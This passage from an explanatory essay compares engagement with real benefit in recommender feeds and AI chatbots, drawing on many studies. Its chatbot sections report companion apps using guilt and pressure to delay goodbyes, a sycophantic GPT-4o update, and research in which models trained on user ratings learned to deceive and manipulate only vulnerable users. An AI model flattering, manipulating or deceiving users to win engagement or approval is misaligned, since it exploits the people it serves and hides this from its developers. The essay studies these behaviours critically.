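Sessions get longer as the benefit falls, reaching a maximum of ten items when p is about 0.83 and the benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the person suddenly quits. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the person quit.

Better content can produce the same session lengths. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the average session also grows from five items to eight, but the benefit rises from 5 to 8. The platform can't tell from an eight-item session whether the person gained 8 or 2.

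Content that is more moreish may also be more valuable, so it is not always worse. Suppose v̄ rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, and declines after that. Until p reaches 0.5, a platform that maximizes engagement also helps the person.

The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. System 1 resembles "wanting" because it keeps people using the platform whether or not they benefit, though a habit would do the same. The model also assumes that people know how much they will gain from a visit on average. Someone who kept overestimating that gain would return to a platform that left them worse off, so even return visits would be poor evidence of benefit.

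### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also said they wanted the tweets this ranking showed them.

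In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

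The tweets that the engagement ranking chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They made people feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

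People wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political tweets selected by engagement less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political tweets, but it doesn't show that people dislike their feeds in general.

The study is weaker evidence about liking, because asking whether someone wants to see more of something measures cognitive wanting. A person might enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still prefer to see fewer such jokes. The participants also read every tweet for a survey, although they would normally scroll past some. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

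The ranking formula may explain some of the anger. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, discusses the formula's weights, which Twitter published a few weeks after the experiment. A predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like as much as half a retweet. If people often reply to tweets that annoy them, this formula would favor annoying tweets.

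A later study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), suggests that the problem outlasted that formula. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with posts in each person's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a person's values than posts that matched them. Such a post may still be worth reading, though, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a failure.

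### The trouble with ranking by what people say they want

Milli's group also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had collected for that person. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the ones ranked highest by engagement, and people felt happier after reading them.

But the selection reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side. It also removed hostility toward the reader's own side, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Such a feed might be more pleasant but still make people more convinced that their opponents are the hostile ones. The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets available, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. With millions of tweets to choose from, a platform might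 find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and did not show people more from their own side. Breaking ties this way requires the platform to decide that hostility is bad, which is a judgment about what people should see as well as what they want to see.

People may also be less honest in stating their preferences than in acting on them. Someone may ask for documentaries because they would like to be a person who watches them, or because they think the researcher would approve. An overworked nurse who asks for documentaries and then watches comedy every evening may be giving in to temptation, or may have been wrong about what would do them good after a shift.

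### Why platforms still use engagement

The average user of the Chinese platform sees about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform gets data from every video without having to ask the user anything. Few people would answer a survey about each one, and those who answered even a few might differ from those who didn't. Because platforms have so few survey answers, those answers are harder to predict than clicks, which is one reason engagement still dominates ranking.

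Engagement is also fairly hard for users to fake, since watching a video takes time. People who post can exploit it more easily. Someone who wants a wider audience can end every post with a question or an insult and collect replies from people who get little out of answering.

X seems to be trying to prevent this. In December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies no longer count toward a labeled post's score. Mick, who follows the published code, could not confirm that this was already in effect.

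Engagement often reflects what people value too, especially when the system compares similar items that are about equally tempting. If someone watches one guitar lesson to the end and abandons another after ten seconds, the first probably suits them better.

Platforms can use both behavior and surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on ranking at seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers as well as engagement can make people more likely to keep using a platform. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. A platform may be able to remove some content that people regret with little harm to its business, though neither result shows that what is good for users is always good for business.

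### Can a recommender change what people want?

So far, the person's tastes have stayed the same while the system learned them. But what people watch can change what they want to watch next, so a system that plans ahead could increase engagement by changing the person's tastes.

Suppose woodworking videos keep someone watching for 20 minutes a day. Videos about celebrity feuds keep the same person watching for only 15 minutes at first, but each day of watching them adds 3 minutes as the person gets drawn into the story. A system that maximizes today's viewing will show woodworking. Over ten days, woodworking gives 200 minutes and feuds give 285, so a system that maximizes the ten-day total will show feuds, even if nobody programmed it to change the person's tastes.

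*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents an early formal model of how recommenders change what users prefer. In it, a person's preferences determine how much they value each item, and what the system shows them can change those preferences. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. In their simulation, the reinforcement learning system drove users' preferences toward a single point. The myopic system did the same to a lesser degree, so preventing a system from planning ahead would not fully prevent these shifts.

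Carroll's group proposed a way to detect such shifts before releasing a system. Developers would first train a model on past behavior to predict how people's preferences would change under the new recommender. They would then estimate how much people would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed in a way we trust, such as under a recommender that picks items at random. If someone would value their feed at 9 with the preferences the new system gave them, but at 4 with the trusted ones, the gap of 5 is a warning of such a shift.

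By this measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a system penalized for causing such gaps. The penalized system still produced engagement.

A gap does not show that the change was bad. A recommender that introduces someone to jazz may also produce a large gap, and the person may be grateful for the introduction. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes. The model also does not distinguish wanting from liking, because it treats engagement as value. A person whose preferences had shifted toward feuds might enjoy them more or only feel more drawn to them.

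People can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing tastes. Under certain conditions, these users prefer a policy that changes over time over a fixed one, although they consume less content under it. A platform that compared the two policies by consumption would then choose the fixed policy, which these users like less.

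These results come from equations and simulated users that behave as the researchers assume. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that simulations can explore long-term effects that experiments miss, while experiments on real users are more realistic but often short and limited by what platforms allow. Large experiments have reached opposite conclusions about whether recommenders narrow what people see and think. Milli and colleagues cite one on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. That experiment could not test whether ranking changes what everyone posts.

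### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a real recommender system learns from an unusual event. In the spring of 2022, the Chinese platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

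The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall, although only about 18% of them had received a reminder. In the eighth week after the campaign ended, the group's night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in their recommendations was about 4% larger than in the other group's, and the share of books was about 2% smaller.

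Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an existing taste. The system had been showing some people too little celebrity content, learned from their response to the reminders, and then recommended more related entertainment. This is supported by the fact that the categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity content had already tended to see. People also watched a larger proportion of what the system recommended in almost every category, which suggests that the recommendations suited them better.

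This is strong evidence that a brief change in a feed can increase use for weeks, because the platform assigned people at random. Why use increased is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained less than 1% after the campaign, much less than games did, which is surprising if the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. People who stayed up late for a week might also have continued out of habit, and the system might have adapted to what they watch at night.

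Even if the system responded to the reminders, the experiment can't show whether it found an existing taste or helped create a new one, since people would watch more in either case. The researchers measured use, not sleep or enjoyment, so we don't know whether the people who stayed up later were glad they did.

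## Do people come to want AI chatbots more than they like them?

A recommender can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot produces new replies, so its developer can make it warmer or more flattering toward everyone who uses it. People may enjoy a warmer chatbot more, but they may also grow attached to it and keep coming back after the enjoyment has faded, much as incentive-sensitization theory describes in drug addiction.

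Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it produces text. Adding this one made the replies warmer, with more jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made them formal and distant. The researchers used a vector rather than an instruction to be warm because users can override an instruction by asking for a different style.

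The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, with strengths from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

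### Less engaging, harder to leave

The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on 100-point scales:

| Measure | Average lead of warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not reliable) | No reliable change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
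| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 at the end | Not tracked weekly |

The warm versions' lead in ratings of how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. Their ratings fell by about 3 points, while ratings of the cold versions rose by almost 4, so people getting tired of the warm versions could explain only about half of the change.

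Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a score based on questions about depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small benefit is unlikely. But the comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, so it can't show whether talking to either kind is better than not talking to a chatbot.

Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Engagement ratings, sadness and intentions to seek companionship all peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to a steering strength of about 0.28. Steering also made the model more sycophantic (inclined to flatter users or agree with them), so some of the attachment may be a response to agreement rather than warmth.

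### Is sadness at parting a form of wanting?

Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by sadness. Each Friday, people rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness is quite different from the approach and effort that indicate "wanting" in rats. Someone can be sad at the end of a vacation without feeling an urge to go back, and may be sad because they enjoyed it, so the question may partly measure liking.

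Its meaning also changed during the study. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have had more to be sad about without being any more attached than the week before. The impending loss could also explain the faster rise for warm versions, since people found those more appealing.

Intentions to seek companionship are closer to desire, but only to cognitive wanting. The researchers also tested behavior once, at the end, by telling people that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it, and these people had reported much more sadness than the others (66 versus 36). However, people were not reliably more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to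 the coldest version. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite.

A better measure of "wanting" would be how often people open the chatbot when nobody asks them to. The researchers couldn't measure that in this trial because they paid people to talk on a fixed schedule.

### Could the attachment be healthy?

Excitement also fades in good friendships and marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues argue that something else happened with the chatbots, because people felt less understood as the weeks passed and their health did not improve. The decline in feeling understood is a fair point, although people with warm versions still felt more understood than people with cold ones. The lack of health improvement is weaker evidence, because ten minutes a day with a new human friend might not change someone's depression score within a month either.

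The researchers also looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month:

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But this group includes people who used cold versions of the chatbot and people whose sadness or liking changed only slightly. Sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, we would expect 28% to show both, more than the 23% who did. As measured here, wanting and liking mostly moved together.

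The randomized comparison is better evidence. Warm versions led about one extra person in 23 to show this pattern. The increase was one in 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one. Warmth therefore seems to make wanting and liking diverge in a small minority of people, though the measure of wanting is doubtful.

### Comparing a month with a single session

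People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the difference may not reflect growing attachment. People willing to commit to 20 sessions may already have been fonder of chatbots, or more conscientious about finishing things properly.

The two groups also reported their intentions to seek companionship at different times, one just after their last conversation and the other a month after their only one. It is therefore safer to compare the warm and cold versions within each study. Warmth raised intentions by 5.8 points in the month-long trial and by an unreliable 1.3 points in the single-session study. This fits the idea that repetition matters, but the effect of a single session could also have started larger and faded.

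The same problem affects the evidence on whether chatbots help at all. People who discussed politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, but people who discussed personal matters did not. Within the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, personal conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones. This difference is very small, and it could mean that political conversations helped rather than that personal ones did harm.

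### What other trials found

A chatbot's appeal does not always fade with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful and competent. Giving it personal information about the user did not change this, just as memory of past conversations did not affect appeal in Kirk's trial. These results show no sign of wanting decoupling from liking, though five days may be too short for people to get bored, and finding a chatbot useful is not the same as enjoying it.

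*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked whether people had carried on. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Continued use is closer to a measure of pursuit than sadness is, because nobody was paying people to continue. However, only 65 people in each group answered, and people who seek out a companion app may respond differently from people assigned to one.

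*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where participants had started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used it more because they were having a lonely month.

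Fang's group assigned the type of chatbot at random. People given an emotionally expressive voice version used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. At equal amounts of use, the voice group was less dependent on the chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if engaging design created dependence. Adjusting for use is risky, though, because the voice itself affected how long people talked, and listening to an answer takes longer than reading it. Participants also received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so their use was not entirely a free choice.

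Longer studies have to rely on people who already use companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavily involved reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link between heavy involvement and lower well-being. The researchers measured all three in the follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they have lost touch with friends.

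People may also choose a chatbot that makes the rest of their social life seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Yet 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic chatbot when they were also offered neutral and challenging ones. They may well have liked it, and if so, neither wanting nor liking it was a good guide to whether it benefited them.

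### Chatbots that delay goodbyes

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye in ways that keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user in 200 brief chats on each of six apps and end each chat by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The audit can't show whether companies designed these replies, since a model might also learn them from fiction or from training on engagement.

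The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and had to send a goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed an average of 16 seconds. When the chatbot claimed to exist only for them, they stayed 42 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral reply.

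In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but left enjoyment at about 57. As with "wanting," a cue increased pursuit without increasing pleasure. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) likewise reports that enjoyment did not rise with engagement. However, people rated how fun they expected it would be to continue, and nobody measured how much they enjoyed the extra minute.

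People also kept chatting for other reasons. In the first experiment, 250 conversations continued after a manipulative reply. People responded politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. Some people stayed only to complain. An app that counted all these messages as engagement would be including messages from people who were trying to leave.

The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, may not drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. A reply that described grabbing the user's arm raised this rating from 46 to 74, but with the promise of one more thing it was 43. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat if they sense manipulation, but they have to notice it first. Karpas reports that most American state bills on chatbots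 focus on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Telling them would not help here, because the people in these experiments already knew.

### How training on approval can go wrong

A chatbot can acquire such habits even if no one intends it. If the reward in reinforcement learning comes from people's reactions to a single conversation, training will favor whatever appeals at first. In Kirk's trial, a developer who looked only at the first conversation would have seen an 11-point advantage for warmth, almost three times the advantage that remained after 20.

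OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

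The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up is closer to liking than to wanting, since people give it just after reading a reply. Someone told that their reckless plan is brilliant may enjoy hearing it. It was a mistake to treat that pleasure as evidence that the reply had helped.

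A chatbot can also manipulate only a few of its users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

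An example shows why training would favor manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from half of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 90% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone lowers approval by about 19 percentage points, while manipulating only the vulnerable raises it by 0.8. A developer who checks a random sample of conversations would find nothing wrong in 98% of them. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens with real ones.

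### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how regularly they come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

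Return visits, another form of engagement, are probably a better sign of benefit than time spent chatting, since a good answer can end a conversation quickly. But people also return to slot machines, and in Kirk's trial, warmth increased participants' intentions to seek AI companionship without making the chatbot more helpful.

Some evidence bears on whether OpenAI's practice matches its statement. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it compares new models partly by ratings and "usage patterns" before deciding whether to launch them. A *New York Times* investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reported that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT to increase engagement. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died. These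 cases can't show how common such crises are among ChatGPT's users or how many would have happened anyway.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its safety measures but still treats returning users as a key measure of success and has made ChatGPT warmer again. Both this report and OpenAI's own statement indicate that return visits matter to the company. But the number of visits doesn't show whether people come back because the chatbot saved them time or because they miss it.

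## What evidence would separate benefit from mere pull?

Suppose someone spends 40 minutes a day on each of two apps. The next day they are glad they used app A, and they miss its lessons when they lose access to it. They regret using app B and barely miss it once its notifications stop. Usage records would make the two apps look equally valuable, so a researcher or a learning system needs other evidence.

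### Asking people afterward

One option is to ask people how much they regret each session after it ends. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used an app that took screenshots as people used their phones, then showed them each session and had them rate their regret on a seven-point scale. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), the length of a session accounted for about 4% of the variation in regret (r = 0.20), while how far people felt they had overrun their intended time accounted for about 23% (r = 0.48). But people who feel guilty about their phones might exaggerate both the overrun and the regret.

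Pull can also affect ratings. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model this by giving each item an enrichment value, meaning what the person really gets from it, and a temptation value, meaning its immediate appeal:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

They assume that enrichment gets more weight in ratings (f) than in choices (c), because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation gets the remaining weight. If c is 0.4 and f is 0.8, a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 gets a choice score of 4.4 and a rating score of 6.8. A gossip clip with enrichment 2 and temptation 8 gets a choice score of 5.6 and a rating score of 3.2. The person picks the clip but rates the documentary higher, and a system given both weights could calculate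 the enrichment values from the choice and rating scores.

If f equals c, perhaps because the person is still excited when they answer, the rating adds no information beyond the choice. That is a reason to wait a day before asking, but waiting gives people time to forget what they enjoyed or to decide that they should have been doing something else. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) cautions that people often can't explain their preferences, so they may be unable to tell a researcher whether pull or benefit kept them watching.

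### Surveys as a ranking signal

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of the workshop of platform experts mentioned earlier. It reports that five of the seven platforms already surveyed a small random sample of users about particular posts and predicted how everyone else would answer. At one platform, the predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers.

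Wording strongly affects survey answers. Most people give a post 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked if it was worth their time, so YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, which gives a delayed rating but leaves out anyone who regretted the session so much that they never came back.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since reported better predictions from a model trained on answers to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Of the videos it predicted would match, 63.2% did, compared with 48.3% under the previous method. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that the feed came to match people's interests better, but it doesn't show that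 the feed benefited them, because someone with an eating disorder might say that diet videos match their interests "a great deal".

Several of these projects also judge their success partly by engagement, the measure they were meant to improve on. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found better questionnaire answers, but it also treats longer watch time as a sign of "sustained user value". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists watch time and time in the app among its "user satisfaction metrics". If satisfaction includes watch time, a feed that people can't stop watching will count as satisfying.

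In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta's users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers were better at predicting whether people came back the next day than answers about interest or whether a video was worth their time. But like return visits, these answers could reflect pull as well as benefit.

### Returning after a gap

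The timing of return visits may be more informative than their number. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that each session makes further visits more likely for two reasons. Impulse has a strong effect that fades quickly, and benefit has a weaker effect that lasts longer. At time t after a session, the extra rate of visits is:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is impulse and the second is benefit. Each α is the average number of extra visits that a session directly causes for that reason, and each β is how fast the effect fades. Agarwal's group used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 in most simulations. If we measure time in days and set both α's to 0.25, impulse and benefit cause equally many extra visits, but 98% of the visits from impulse come within a day, compared with 63% of those from benefit. The system can estimate which content has the lasting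 effect by comparing what people saw in each session with when they came back.

The researchers proved that the method works if their assumptions hold, and they recovered the right values from simulated data, but they have not tested it on real users. The method can't separate impulse from benefit when the two fade at the same rate. The proof also assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds adapt to past visits.

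A more serious objection is that craving can last. *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers* found that drug cues produced more craving in people who had been abstinent for three months than in those abstinent for 6 or 14 days, although craving was lower again in those abstinent for six months or a year. *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* describes a similar growth of cue-triggered craving in people with alcohol problems. If someone relapsed after three months, the model would probably attribute the relapse to benefit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behavior.

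This objection may matter less for most social media users. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, a week of restriction did not increase people's desire to use the sites, and they used them less afterward than they had before. But a week may be too short for craving to build up, and an average can hide a minority whose craving increased.

### Taking the product away

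Trials that randomly assign people to stop using a product, like the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments, test more directly whether it benefits them. Well-being is best measured after a delay, because distress in the first few days could be withdrawal, which would make a harmful product look beneficial.

The deactivation experiments found only small average gains, but blocking mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks led to larger ones in another trial. Georgetown University reports that participants halved their screen time to about two and a half hours a day, slept 20 minutes more and improved on measures of mood, anxiety and depression by about as much as people typically do with cognitive-behavioral therapy. Participants knew their internet was blocked, so their expectations may account for some of the improvement. The trial also can't show which apps were doing harm,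 because it removed nearly everything at once, including maps and news.

Removal experiments are too blunt and expensive to guide everyday ranking decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. A learning system that compares thousands of changes can't run such a trial for each, but a platform could run a few to check whether its cheaper measures get the direction of the effect right.

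### Tests from the neuroscience

The animal experiments suggest three further tests of whether a commercial app benefits people. All three are proposals, although companies and researchers have tried parts of them.

**Removing the cues can test whether they drive the behavior.** In Wyvell's experiment, the rats' extra pressing stopped when the sound did. If notifications draw someone to an app, that person should use it less when the notifications stop. Meta (2022) ran this experiment on Instagram, randomly withholding half of the notifications that list new stories. It used the results to estimate how much more likely each person was to use Instagram because of a notification. Meta then sent fewer notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway and concentrated on those whose behavior the notifications changed most. It did not report whether the extra visits benefited anyone.

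An app may benefit people even if they use it less without notifications, because some notifications are useful. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three daily batches were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out. People may therefore feel bad without notifications because they are missing messages, not because they crave the app.

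Continued use is also ambiguous evidence, since habit could sustain it. In another randomized trial, with 205 people, a week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor their total screen time. The length of the test matters too, since a two-week test would miss effects that take longer to appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's analysts, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Their use fell at first, but after a year they were using Facebook more than other users and were more satisfied.

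One test is to make the outcome worse and see whether people still pursue it. A platform could fill the feeds of consenting users with posts they had already seen. If they scrolled for just as long, the value of the posts could hardly be what kept them there. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did something similar with an app they had built. People could open it at any time to dig for gold worth real money. On one day the app showed that their warehouse was full, which made any more gold worthless, though each visit still cost them a little. In the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88% after a few days of training, but by only 72 to 77% after more than a week. Longer use had made people less responsive to the loss of the reward, though most still responded strongly.

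The test works only if the outcome really is worse for each person. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that many people who seem to act from habit in such experiments still want the reward. When the researchers replaced food with money, so that continuing to respond meant a loss, far fewer people persisted. Likewise, people might keep scrolling through a feed full of old posts because they hope to find a new one.

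Stopping also does not show that the original product was good for the person. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviews 11 tests of whether drug use is a habit, eight of which counted against that idea. In three, researchers made tobacco less appealing to young smokers with health warnings, a nicotine spray or as much tobacco as they wanted. The more dependent smokers adjusted their choices as readily as the less dependent ones.

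Fullness weakens the pull of food cues, so a researcher could ask people scrolling a feed whether they have had enough, and see whether those who say yes then stop. If they carry on and regret it the next day, that would suggest pull or habit. But unlike a meal, a feed may offer something new with the next post, so someone who has seen enough cooking videos may still want to see a friend's wedding.

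### How much should each result count?

For the two apps in the opening example, we can treat each result as evidence for one of two explanations, that the person uses the app mainly because it benefits them or mainly because of its pull. Suppose both are equally likely at first. With invented but plausible probabilities, the results change the chance of benefit as follows:

| Result | Likelihood if benefit | Likelihood if pull | App A: chance of benefit | App B: chance of benefit |
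|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it 40 minutes a day | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rates it highly a day later | 80% | 40% | Yes: 67% | No: 25% |
| Still opens it without notifications | 75% | 50% | Yes: 75% | No: 14% |
| Misses its content when it is gone | 60% | 20% | Yes: 90% | No: 8% |

Time spent on an app doesn't help separate benefit from mere pull, because it is equally likely under either explanation. Opening the app without a notification is fairly weak evidence of benefit, since habit could have the same effect. Missing the content is stronger evidence, because a person who only felt drawn to the app would have less reason to miss anything in particular.

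The calculation treats the results as independent, which they may not be. Someone who admires people who speak several languages might both rate a language app highly and say they miss its lessons, whether or not it benefited them. If the last answer therefore added no evidence, the figure for app A would stay at 75%. App B might also have been useful but easy to replace. Researchers would have to collect these measures in removal trials and see which ones predicted changes in people's well-being to find the real probabilities.

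### Gaming, privacy and who decides

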